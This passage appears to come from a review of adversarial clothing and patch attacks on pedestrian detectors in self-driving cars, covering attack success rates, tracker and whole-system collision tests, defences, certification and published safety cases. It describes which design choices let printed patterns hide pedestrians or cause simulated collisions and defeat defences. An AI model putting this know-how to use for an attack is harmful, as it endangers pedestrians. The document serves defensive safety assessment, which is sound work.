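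A much better test of pedestrians in traffic is Wang, Long and colleagues' *MotionPatch* (2026). The team rebuilt real street scenes in three dimensions from camera and LiDAR recordings, then inserted 14 digital people who walk, run and jump along paths drawn by hand. Parked cars hide them where they should, and the lighting on their clothes follows the scene. The pattern covers the torso, sleeves and trousers. Training used 70 scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, and testing used 18 others plus ten each from nuScenes and Argoverse 2. These are the attack success rates reported as white-box:

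| Scenes | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 85% | 69% | 80% |
| nuScenes | 97% | 80% | 92% |
| Argoverse 2 | 60% | 34% | 60% |

The average success rate is 73%, compared with 44% for the best of 14 earlier attacks and 23% for the 2019 patch. Leaving out the pedestrians' movement during training reduced success against YOLOv5 on Waymo from 85% to 60%, and leaving out the reconstructed scenes reduced it to 62%. Older patterns therefore seem to be weak in traffic scenes largely because of how they were made, not because of a limit on what a pattern can do there.

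Patterns made for YOLOv5 also transferred to 15 other models, with success rates from 82% on SSD to 19% on VisionReasoner-7B, a large model that finds objects from a written request. Two of these transfer results, 68.96% for Faster R-CNN and 79.94% for Deformable DETR, also appear as white-box results on Waymo. Different patterns are unlikely to give rates that match to the second decimal place, so one set is probably mislabelled.

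In simulation, the attack success rate came close to 100% at 25 metres, beyond Feifel and colleagues' braking distance of 22 metres. But the comparison included only adversarial patterns, and in the AdvTiles tests, detectors also missed more people in random camouflage at greater distances. Some of the misses at 25 metres may therefore be due to distance rather than the adversarial patterns.

The physical test is more convincing on this point. The team filmed a walking person and ran YOLOv5 on the video. When the person wore the MotionPatch clothes, the detector found them in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. With a rival pattern, it found them in 94% by day and 80% at night, so neither the light nor a busy pattern alone explains the failure. But the attacker knew the detector, and the test did not include tracking or braking.

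### Whether tracking would catch the person

A car rarely acts on a single frame. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, predicts where the object will be next, and keeps it for a while if the boxes stop. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, turned this into an objection to nearly all patch research of the time. With recommended settings at 30 frames per second, a tracker drops an object only after 60 frames without a matching box. If an attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently, the chance of 60 successes in a row is

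p^60

That is 0.2% for p = 90% and only 30% for p = 98%. Jia and colleagues concluded that no existing attack could do it.

The calculation is correct if frames are independent, but a patch's successes cluster. P³A's detection gap of 69 frames would be too long for this tracker to bridge. The tracker would bridge the gaps of 5 to 12 frames produced by the three rival patches in the same video.

To filter out false alarms, the same settings also require six detections in a row before the tracker accepts a new object. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 7.5% of frames, as in the daytime MotionPatch video, and the frames are independent, the chance that any given six frames in a row all contain a detection is about 2 in 10 million. So tracking protects a pedestrian whom the car has already clearly detected, but it can delay recognition of one whose clothes interfere with detection from the start.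 The objection is strongest for someone who puts on the pattern, or turns to show it, in front of an approaching car.

Jia and colleagues also developed an attack that replaces the object's detection box with one shifted slightly to the side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the object, calculates that the object is moving that way, and moves its predicted position in the same direction. When the true box returns, it no longer matches the prediction, and the object stays untracked until it has been detected another six times. On 20 clips of recorded driving, shifting the box for three frames in a row worked nearly every time, while only hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25% of the time.

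The attack shows that a misplaced box can do more damage than a missing one, yet PASR would score the misplaced box as harmless. The attack is not yet a threat to pedestrians, because the scenarios involved vehicles and the researchers computed the pattern digitally for chosen frames, which a printed shirt can't imitate. The extra delay of six frames is 0.2 seconds, or about 2 metres of travel at 40 km/h.

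### Tests of whole driving systems

The most direct test is to attack a complete driving system and see whether the vehicle crashes. Few researchers had done this by 2022. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences in autonomous driving, found that 16 of 63 works included any test of the whole system. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) classified 21 papers.

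The most relevant experiment is by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier papers that were designed to hide the signs from detectors, and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road, then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car. The car used a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and speed control from the driver-assistance software OpenPilot.

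The attacks hid the stop sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the most effective attack hid it in 71%. Yet the car never ran a stop sign at 40, 48 or 56 km/h. The attacks worked mainly from far away. At 48 km/h the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the range between where the detector first finds the object and where braking becomes too late. They also matched the distribution of object sizes used in training to what a car records during a real approach. An object's height in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed records it at height s in a number of frames proportional to 1/s². Most frames therefore show the object small. With both changes, the share of runs in which the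 car broke the rule rose by about 70 percentage points. At 56 km/h, that share averaged 98% over six combinations of tracker and braking settings, including a tracker that keeps an object for 40 frames in which the detector misses it.

The team ran one experiment on pedestrians, in which they pasted the T-shirt from Xu and colleagues into real video. Each cell gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first for the original pattern and then for the redesigned one.

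| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 48 km/h | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 56 km/h | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

Even the original shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, so the reassuring result for the first stop signs doesn't hold for pedestrians. The redesigned pattern raised the collision rate to 82%.

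It is less clear how much of the 47% is due to the shirt, because the results include no pedestrian in ordinary clothes. Against YOLOv3, the original shirt hid its wearer in 4% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 76% at 20 to 25 metres, although patches usually weaken with distance. The detector may simply have been poor at the longer range. In the same study, YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. The evidence that the redesign improved the shirt is firmer, because the study tested both patterns against the same detectors. The simulator also dropped detections independently within each stretch, which produces shorter gaps than a persistent pattern would and so overstates how much the tracker helps.

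Other whole-system tests had different targets. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that turn images into a driving path without a separate pedestrian detector. On one recorded drive, a patch doubled one planner's collision rate, from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random texture had a 100% attack success rate against another planner but did not change its collision rate, which is a good reason to measure collisions directly. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that parts of a driving system outside the attacked model can change the outcome.

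In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians wear a pattern meant to make a simulated car detect a stop sign. One pedestrian wearing the pattern did not stop the car in any of ten runs. When two pedestrians walked along with the car, each wearing half the pattern, it stopped in five of ten runs. It stopped in three when two pedestrians wore an ordinary picture of a red flower, and in one when they wore plain shirts. With ten runs per condition, these results don't establish that the adversarial pattern worked better than the flower. The experiment suggests that a pattern has to stay in view for some time to affect the car.

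Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that put patterned clothing on a simulated pedestrian to make the driving agent Transfuser speed up and hit the pedestrian. They criticise it because the pedestrian stands motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car. Of these whole-system tests, only that attack and the T-shirt experiment were meant to make the car run over a pedestrian.

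### LiDAR and other sensors

A printed pattern hardly changes the shape that LiDAR measures. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) notes that an unattacked sensor may correct the combined result, and therefore presents a physical object designed to fool both sensors at once. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, still calls it a significant challenge to deceive both sensors with a single method, since most attackers need separate tools, such as stickers for the camera and lasers for LiDAR.

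How much a second sensor helps depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose the camera misses a person in patterned clothes 80% of the time and the LiDAR misses them 5% of the time, independently. If the car needs only one sensor to detect the person, it misses them 4% of the time. If it requires both, to avoid braking for false detections, it misses them 81% of the time, slightly more than with the camera alone.

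Some real designs for combining camera and LiDAR depend on the camera. *You Can't See Me* (2022) tested three designs, with pedestrians among the targets. One looks for LiDAR points only inside regions proposed by the camera model. Another compares the two sensors' boxes and can reject an object when they overlap by less than half. The researchers used lasers to remove LiDAR points, and detection dropped severely even though the camera still worked. They did not try attacking the camera instead, but a shirt that keeps the camera model from proposing a region should defeat the first design, and a shirt that leaves only a fragmentary box could make the second reject the pedestrian.

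Some evidence suggests that attacking only the camera can make a driving system fail even if it also has LiDAR. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera images of Transfuser and Interfuser, two simulated driving agents that use both sensors. They imitated blur from sound waves and electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. The agents' driving scores fell by up to 99%. These results refute the general claim that LiDAR makes up for a bad camera, but they don't show that clothing could have the same effect, because the attacks change far more of the image than a shirt does.

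The objection that other sensors would still detect the pedestrian doesn't apply to a car that relies on cameras alone. It is strong if the car's LiDAR can trigger braking by itself, since an attacker would then need more than printed cloth. Radar might offer similar protection, but these experiments combined only cameras and LiDAR. None of them tested a real car with both sensors driving towards a person in adversarial clothing.

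## Defences and proofs against patches

A car maker that can't count on LiDAR to find the people its camera misses could try to make the camera's detector resist patches. It can support a claim of resistance either by attacking the defended detector and showing that it still finds people, or by proving that no pattern within a stated threat model can hide a given person. The attack test is most informative when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and design the pattern to defeat it.

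### How the defences work

Most defences change the image before it reaches the detector. LGS suppresses regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many patches. Jedi and IDBD flag regions with high entropy (roughly, an unusually mixed set of pixel values), and Jedi then paints over them. SAC and NAPGuard use a second neural network trained to recognise patches.

Other defences work inside the detector. A patch has to outweigh the evidence that a person is present, so it tends to produce unusually large internal values. FNC caps these values everywhere, while APE first locates suspicious regions and caps the values only there.

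Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, put a patterned border around the image. They optimise the border to restore the detector's original output, in competition with a patch optimised to hide people, until neither improves. The border covers none of the scene, and the detector stays the same.

Adversarial training changes the detector. It looks for model settings θ that minimise

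E over images x of [ max over allowed disturbances δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

The inner maximisation finds the disturbance that most degrades the current model's performance, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to reduce that effect. In most such work the disturbance is faint noise over the whole image, which an attacker could not reproduce by printing a patch on clothing.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, added patches to this training. With patches alone, Faster R-CNN scored an average precision of 35 against the 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues, compared with 37 for an undefended detector. Combining patches with faint noise raised the score to 73, and concentrating the patches on the most vulnerable parts of each person raised it to 78. Making the training patches much larger worsened the results. Li and colleagues guess that a large patch covers so much of the person that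 the model has little left to learn from.

### Tests with and without an adaptive attacker

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine defences on 94 patches made for undefended detectors. Without a defence, the average precision for people was 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77. NutNet uses a model of ordinary images to locate pixels that don't fit.

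How accurately a defence located patches was a poor predictor of how well the defended detector found people. NAPGuard located patches best, but detectors defended by NutNet found people slightly more reliably. Defences that learn from examples also struggle with unfamiliar patterns. With SAC, average precision was 34 against the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues and 4 against another pattern, neither of which was in its training data. Retraining SAC on a more varied collection that still excluded both patterns raised these scores to 64 and 71.

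When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against the defences themselves, SAC was easy to bypass and a slower method called PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's resistance to its complexity, which makes it hard to calculate how each pixel of a pattern affects the result. That is a weak basis for a safety claim, because a working pattern may still exist even if the usual way of searching for one works badly. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

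Li and colleagues tested many defences for Faster R-CNN against adaptive attacks. The table gives the average precision for detecting people. The patch results use INRIA photographs, and the clothing results use a rendered person wearing the 2022 texture or the 2023 camouflage.

| Defence | No attack | 2019 patch | 2022 texture | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 37 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
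| LGS | 96 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| SAC | 96 | 57 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92 | 64 | 2 | 0.7 |
| FNC | 97 | 53 | 6 | 6 |
| Defensive frame | 69 | 19 | 2 | 6 |
| Training on faint noise | 96 | 56 | 31 | 40 |
| PBCAT | 95 | 78 | 60 | 56 |

LGS and the frame made the detector perform worse against the patch than it did with no defence. Several other defences helped against the patch but largely failed against adversarial clothing. Only adversarial training kept a useful share of its performance against clothing, even though its training images contained no adversarial clothes. The benefit depends on the detector, however. When Li and colleagues applied PBCAT to DN-DETR, a transformer, it scored only 17 against the 2022 texture.

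### One outfit against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* moved attacks on defences from simulation to real clothing. The researchers optimised a shirt and trousers against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one undefended, one trained on faint noise, and one protected by FNC. They then tested the outfit on all three and on seven other defences not used to design it.

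The digital column below gives average precision, so lower values mean a more successful attack. The physical columns give the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, first for an outfit designed only against the undefended detector and then for the joint outfit.

| Defence | Digital score, joint outfit | Missed, simple outfit | Missed, joint outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 96% | 96% |
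| Training on faint noise | 11 | 5% | 65% |
| FNC | 4 | 95% | 98% |
| LGS | 1 | 28% | 83% |
| IDBD | 0.8 | 25% | 70% |
| SAC | 0.6 | 96% | 96% |
| APE | 0.4 | 92% | 95% |
| Defensive frame | 2 | 73% | 81% |
| Jedi | 17 | 79% | 88% |
| NAPGuard | 0.6 | 96% | 96% |

The row for adversarial training shows how much more effective an adaptive attacker can be. The detector missed 5% of frames with the simple outfit, 65% with the joint outfit and 77% with an outfit designed against it alone. An attacker might also do better against the seven defences outside the joint design by targeting them directly.

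SAC and NAPGuard had the same miss rates as the undefended detector for all four outfits in the study, so they apparently removed nothing that affected detection. In digital tests with harmless random clothing, SAC also cut average precision from 89 to 48. A defence like this could make a car worse at detecting people in ordinary patterned clothes.

The study counted a miss whenever no box overlapped the wearer by more than 0.5, so some misses may be detections with badly placed boxes. When the wearer faced the camera at 4 metres, every defence missed them in more than 80% of frames. Most defences did better at longer range, but the adversarially trained detector did worse, probably because such models are poor at finding small objects, which is a serious drawback in a car.

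### Why garments undo these defences

The same study measured the effect of patch size separately. The standard test patch is a square with sides 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. For a person 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the sides are about 22 pixels and the patch covers 12% of the box. At this size, Faster R-CNN scored at least 53 with FNC and 37 without it. With sides 1.5 times as long, the patch covers 26% of that box, and patches designed against FNC eliminated its advantage. Patches of that size designed without knowledge of FNC still left the score above 60, so a test without an adaptive attacker would not have revealed this failure.

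A larger pattern gives the attacker more pixels to work with. It also stops patch removal from working as a defence, because blanking out a small card leaves the head, arms and legs visible, while blanking out a whole outfit removes most of the person. Defences trained to spot square patches may not recognise the outfit at all, because it has no border inside the clothing to separate it from ordinary fabric.

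### Separating a pattern by its contrast

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a defence meant to handle adversarial clothing. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe that adversarial patterns have unusually strong contrast at several scales. Their method, ASD, measures that contrast with a wavelet transform, blurs the regions where it is too high, and passes the result to the detector.

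The transform works on blocks of two by two pixels. If the brightness values are a and b in the top row and c and d below, it calculates

left–right difference = (b + d − a − c) / 2

top–bottom difference = (c + d − a − b) / 2

diagonal difference = (a + d − b − c) / 2

A block with 0.2 in its left column and 0.8 in its right has a left–right difference of 0.6, and its other two differences are zero. The threshold at this scale is 0.17, so ASD would blur a region full of such blocks. ASD then repeats the calculation on a half-size version of the image to catch coarser patterns. Since coarse contrast may also be the outline of a distant person, ASD runs the detector on four versions of the image, from unblurred to blurred at three scales, and merges the detected boxes.

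An attacker could avoid the blur by keeping the pattern faint, so Zhang and colleagues combine ASD with a detector that was trained on faint noise and should resist such a pattern. They tested this with three adaptive attacks based on the 2019 patch. The first calculated the effect of each pixel through both the blurring step and the detector. The second added a penalty for contrast, and the third restricted the whole pattern to a brightness range of 0.17. With ASD alone, the third attack reduced average precision to 59. With the combination, the lowest average precision across the three attacks was 88.

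Results against the strongest adaptive attack on Faster R-CNN were:

| Defence | 2019 patch | T-shirt | 2022 texture | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on faint noise | 55 | 10 | 29 | 40 |
| The same with NAPGuard | 82 | 37 | 28 | 41 |
| ASD alone | 59 | 60 | 16 | 5 |
| The same training with ASD | 88 | 62 | 70 | 55 |

This is a real improvement, but the score of 55 against camouflage is still far below the 96 the detector reaches on photographs without an attack. The full method is also slower, taking 57 milliseconds per image instead of 23 on one graphics card.

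Zhang and colleagues also report a perfect score with ASD on videos of people in real adversarial clothes. The clothes were designed to fool the undefended detector, and nobody printed any designed against ASD. Adversarial training alone already scored 99 and 100 on the clothes tested. The test is comparable to the one with the simple outfit in the clothing study, where adversarial training also looked nearly perfect until the researchers designed an outfit against it.

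The digital tests also leave out an important attack, as Zhang and colleagues did not try ASD against clothing with unrestricted patterns. The 2022 texture must repeat across the cloth, and the 2023 camouflage must use four colours. The clothing study dropped both restrictions and reduced an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to a score of 6, compared with 29 and 40 for the restricted patterns.

The argument for combining the two parts also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a faint pattern produces only small wavelet differences, but the combination relies on the converse, that small differences imply a faint pattern, which is false. A shirt that fades gradually from black to white differs greatly from a plain grey one, but its neighbouring pixels barely differ. ASD also converts the image to greyscale before measuring contrast, so red and green squares of equal brightness would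 register as a blank surface. It is unclear whether patterns of either kind could hide a person. The attack that penalised contrast could in principle have found them, and the detector still scored 88, which is somewhat reassuring. However, none of the three attacks specifically targeted them.

### Proof by masking

A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no attack within the threat model can hide the object. A defence can obtain one by covering up the patch without knowing where it is.

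In a simple example, an image is divided into a four-by-four grid of squares. A pedestrian stands in the third column, with head, chest, hips and feet in rows 1 to 4. The attacker may fill any one square with any pattern. The defence makes 16 copies of the image, blanks a different square in each, runs an ordinary detector on all of them and keeps every box the detector finds.

Wherever the patch is, one of the copies has it blanked out, and that copy looks the same whatever the attacker printed. A tester can therefore take a clean photograph, blank each square in turn, and check whether the detector still finds the pedestrian. If it does so all 16 times, no pattern in any single square can hide this pedestrian from the defence.

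This version requires the defender to know the patch size in advance. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement by drawing lines across the image and blanking everything on one side of a line. Our grid has three vertical and three horizontal lines, and blanking each side of each line in turn gives 12 copies of the image. The table shows how much of the pedestrian remains in the most useful copy without the patch.

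| Position of the pattern | Blanked area | What remains of the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the pedestrian, in column 1 | Column 1 | Everything |
| Head | Row 1 | Chest, hips and feet |
| Chest | Rows 1 and 2 | Hips and feet |
| Hips | Rows 3 and 4 | Head and chest |
| Feet | Row 4 | Head, chest and hips |
| Chest and hips (a long shirt) | Rows 2 to 4 | Head |
| Chest, hips and feet (a whole outfit) | Rows 2 to 4 | Head |

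A defence can easily remove a patch beside the pedestrian, because a line can separate the two. If the patch is on the chest, the defence must also discard part of the person, and the detector then has to recognise a pedestrian from the hips and feet.

The proof also has to cover the masked copies in which the patch is still visible, where the attacker can make the detector produce false boxes. These can't delete a correct box directly, but the attacker might exploit ObjectSeeker's clean-up step. To avoid duplicates, this step drops a box found in a masked copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a box found in the original image. An attacker could try to make the detector produce a box in the original image that contains the correct one but lies mostly outside it.

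Xiang and colleagues show that this can only go so far. Let m be the area of the good box, o the part of it that lies outside the person, and g the area of the person's true box. Any box that swallows the good one must cover a share of the person greater than

(0.6 × m − o) / g

Suppose the pedestrian's box is 40 by 100 pixels, or 4,000 pixels in all, and the detector finds the hips and feet with a 2,000-pixel box that lies entirely on the person. The guaranteed share is 0.6 × 2,000 / 4,000 = 30%. If 1,250 of the 2,000 pixels lay outside the person, the result would be negative, so there would be no guarantee.

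The usual certificate requires only that this share be above zero. It therefore guarantees a correctly labelled box that overlaps the person, but the box could be far too large or cover only the feet.

### How many people the proof covers

Certified recall is the share of real objects for which the proof succeeds. Xiang and colleagues measured it for one square patch covering 1% of the image, with YOLOR as the underlying detector. They compared ObjectSeeker with DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence from 2021 that raises an alarm when it detects a possible attack. VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and KITTI contains driving images. A "far" patch is more than a tenth of the image away from the object, and an "on" patch overlaps the object's box. Each cell gives ObjectSeeker's result first and DetectorGuard's second.

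| Dataset | Far | Close | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 59% / 33% | 47% / 25% | 18% / 12% |
| COCO | 42% / 14% | 29% / 8% | 16% / 3% |
| KITTI | 82% / 24% | 49% / 8% | 10% / 0.7% |

The KITTI figures combine cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and Xiang and colleagues give no separate figure for pedestrians. Larger objects are easier to certify, so the figure for pedestrians is probably lower than the figure for cars.

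For driving images, the proof succeeds for about one object in ten when the patch may be on the object. Certified recall is a suitable measure for a claim about patches because it estimates how often the detector withstands every attack within the threat model. But a guarantee for 10% of objects would be of little use to a safety case that needs nearly all of them. The criterion is also lenient about how much of the object the box must cover. On VOC, certified recall falls from 18% to about 4% when averaged over stricter requirements.

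Part of the difficulty comes from measuring the patch against the image instead of the person. KITTI images are roughly 1,240 by 375 pixels, so a square patch covering 1% of the image is about 68 pixels wide. It could completely hide a pedestrian 60 pixels tall, and no detector could find them. A 24 cm print on the chest of a distant pedestrian covers far fewer pixels. Certifying detectors against patches sized in proportion to the person would be more relevant to car makers, and it might succeed more often.

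The 90% without a certificate aren't necessarily vulnerable. The proof lets the attacker set each pixel of the patch to any value, including colours that no printer can produce, and it must hold for every patch position. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker with YOLOv3 scored 69 against one strong patch, and NutNet scored 87. ObjectSeeker's score comes with a guarantee for some of the people, whereas NutNet's could fall if someone designs a better attack.

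### Computing cost and use on the road

ObjectSeeker normally uses 30 lines in each direction, so the detector must process 120 masked copies of every frame as well as the original. With 10 lines, smaller images and eight graphics cards, Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 images per second, with little loss of certified recall. A car would have to carry that hardware for the pedestrian detector alone. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time, and on KITTI it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of clean images, which at 30 frames per second averages one every 17 seconds.

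Two pedestrians in shirts printed with patches are enough to break the assumption of a single patch. Handling a second patch takes much more computation, because the defence has to try pairs of masks. Xiang and colleagues tested two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 VOC photographs. Certified recall was 5% for patches on the object. This figure is an estimate, not a full proof, because they checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses an image generator to replace patches with harmless content, found that ObjectSeeker's performance dropped significantly on INRIA photographs where several people carried patches.

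Certification also takes place before the car is on the road. It requires a clean image and the person's true bounding box, and the system has neither in traffic. The defence still runs there, but nobody can tell whether a particular pedestrian is among the certified 10%.

*MRCert* (2026) points out that earlier certificates based on masking and guaranteed alarms offer no guarantee for an image that already contains a patch, and it presents the first such method to certify both clean and patched images. *CertMask* (2025) improves the masks, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) extends guaranteed alarms to more images. The latter method stopped more than 80% of real patch attacks in every setting tested. The tests used traffic signs and other pictures that need only a single label, so the results don't carry over directly to finding several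 people in a street. In this literature, "certified detection" means detecting the attack, which does not locate the pedestrian.

### Clothing and the size of the patch

ObjectSeeker's masks don't depend on the size of the patch, so a tester could apply the same proof to clothing by treating the whole garment as one large patch. The proof would remain valid but would rarely succeed, because a mask that removes a long shirt or a whole outfit leaves little more than the pedestrian's head (see the last two rows of the grid table). The detector would have to find people reliably from their heads alone at braking distance, where a head may be only a few pixels wide.

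A 1% certificate does not apply to clothing that covers more than 1% of the image, and a shirt exceeds that limit once the car is close enough. In a KITTI image, a pedestrian 200 pixels tall might have a torso 60 pixels wide and 80 tall, which is 4,800 pixels and just over the limit. When the pedestrian is further away, the shirt is well within the limit but covers the same share of the body, so a mask that removes the shirt still removes most of the evidence that somebody is there.

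## What published safety cases did with robustness

No defence or proof yet rules out attacks with printed clothing, so a safety case for a pedestrian detector has to deal with them another way. Car makers keep most of their safety cases private, so the published examples come from researchers, some of whom work at or with companies such as Bosch and Wayve.

### A robustness goal without tests

In 2018 Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, who all worked at Bosch, outlined a GSN argument for a camera-based pedestrian detector. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the paper. Its top goal is that the detector "meets its intended functionality". Three branches below it deal with different sources of failure:

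- Underspecification: the specification covers less than the detector will meet on the road. If nobody lists firefighters as a kind of pedestrian, the training images may contain none and the detector may miss them.
- Semantic gap: the safety goals depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which people and places the test images have to represent.
- Deductive gap: engineers make wrong assumptions when they turn the specification into a model, or the model learns the wrong features.

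The third branch contains the goal "ML function is sufficiently robust". As evidence, the team proposed tests with adversarial attacks, faulty inputs and inputs that differ from the training data. They knew of no general way to prevent attacks and recommended special caution.

But the team ran no tests and did not define "sufficiently" with a number. Even the ordinary detection requirements use placeholders, such as fewer than W false negatives per 1,000 frames. The team left out results and figures deliberately, because they would depend on the system, task and environment.

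That is reasonable for an outline, but the robustness goal would cause trouble for anyone completing it because it combines accidental faults with attacks. A reviewer who looked only at the combined goal might miss that a detector had coped with the faults but failed against an attack. Separate goals for faults and attacks would make that failure visible.

### Requirements that the data could not meet

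Two years later, Gauerhof and a larger team from Bosch and the University of York tried the approach on a real detector. They started with the requirement that the car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derived requirements for the detector and its data from it. They trained the detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and then checked which claims they could support.

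| Requirement | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RQ1 | When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position | Log-average miss rate of 29.03% overall and 46.78% for small figures |
| RQ2 | The detector performs as required in every situation within the ODD | Impossible to assess with these images |
| RQ3 | The detector performs as required despite defined component failures | Impossible to assess without a model of sensor wear or images from worn sensors |
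| RQ13 | The data include enough examples of the effects of known system failures | Not met |

RQ1 specifies no acceptable miss rate, so a result of 29.03% neither meets nor breaches it. The related limit of one missed frame in five is a usable threshold, but the team could not yet test it on video.

The 50 metres in RQ1 come from a calculation about comfortable braking. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h slows by 20 km/h each second, and conclude that it needs about 50 metres to stop. Because the car slows steadily, it would stop after three seconds and 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres only if it kept its full speed for those three seconds. The requirement is therefore stricter than the calculation justifies, and the extra 25 metres give the car about 1.5 seconds to react before braking.

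The pedestrians who matter for RQ1 are small in the image. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 50-degree horizontal field of view, a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian 50 metres away is about 47 pixels tall. The detector did worst on the smallest group tested, pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall. Gauerhof and colleagues judged JAAD inappropriate for this requirement because most pedestrians in the dataset are much closer to the car.

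They also calculated separate results for snow. These are the log-average miss rates for pedestrians whom nothing hides:

| Height in pixels | Whole dataset | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 39.30% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 13.78% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 9.08% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 4.44% |

Detection of small pedestrians was better in snow, but this doesn't show that snow helps. The snow was lying on the ground, so nothing fell between the camera and the pedestrian, and a dark coat may stand out well against white. The videos also cover only five locations, most were filmed at one, and the snowy scenes may have been easier. For pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall, detection was worse in snow, and among those more than 75% hidden, the rate rose from 25.72% to 32.21%.

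At best, then, the table is evidence about snow on the ground at a few crossings. The ODD covers UK roads by day in variable weather, including fog, but JAAD has no fog, no UK crossings, and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. More data could fill these gaps, and the team suggests collecting some in the UK.

Sensor wear was harder to deal with. The team could not test RQ3 because there was no validated way to simulate scratches and ageing, and there were no images from worn cameras.

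Adversarial attacks come up only in the assessment of RQ13. Gauerhof and colleagues say the requirement is not met because the data contain no examples of system failures and because nobody had tested the model with adversarial attacks. RQ13 concerns failures such as a scratched lens, so the lack of adversarial testing doesn't follow from its wording as a reason. Neither RQ13 nor any of the team's other requirements mentions an attacker.

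This accurately records that attack tests are missing, but the proposed remedy could hide the omission. The remedy is to identify the failures, document them and add matching images to the data. An engineer who did this only for scratched lenses would meet RQ13 as written, and the safety case would no longer list the attack tests as missing, even though nobody had run them. A separate requirement for attacks, with its own threat model, would prevent this.

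### A complete case for a clear day

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they call a complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and the team warns against using it in a real car. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it is too unfamiliar. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks.

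The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York with six stages:

1. Scope: decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. Requirements: turn these into requirements for the model.
3. Data: specify and produce the images for training and testing.
4. Learning: train the model and test it internally.
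5. Verification: have independent testers check it on images that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: test the model inside the complete system.

Each stage ends with its own argument in GSN, and together the stages produce 34 documents or other items of evidence. The method does not prescribe which hazards to consider, so a team can complete all six stages without mentioning attacks.

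SMIRK has four robustness requirements for pedestrians within 50 metres. The first, that the detector performs as required in all situations within the ODD, is nearly word for word Gauerhof and colleagues' RQ2. The other three are that it identifies pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance.

SMIRK's ODD is far smaller than the one for the UK crossings. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The sun is overhead, the air is clear and the sensors are clean. The same sentence about "all situations" therefore doesn't cover fog, rain, snow, darkness or dirt. Borg and colleagues openly chose this minimal domain so that they could finish the case, which is legitimate, but it means the case provides no evidence about robustness to weather.

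The simulator also narrows the claim about appearance, because "irrespective of appearance" covers only the eight figures in SMIRK's catalogue, who wear casual, business or work clothes. SMIRK's ODD can therefore exclude a pedestrian in a patterned shirt, which an ODD for a real road could hardly do. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and kept three others for the independent verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

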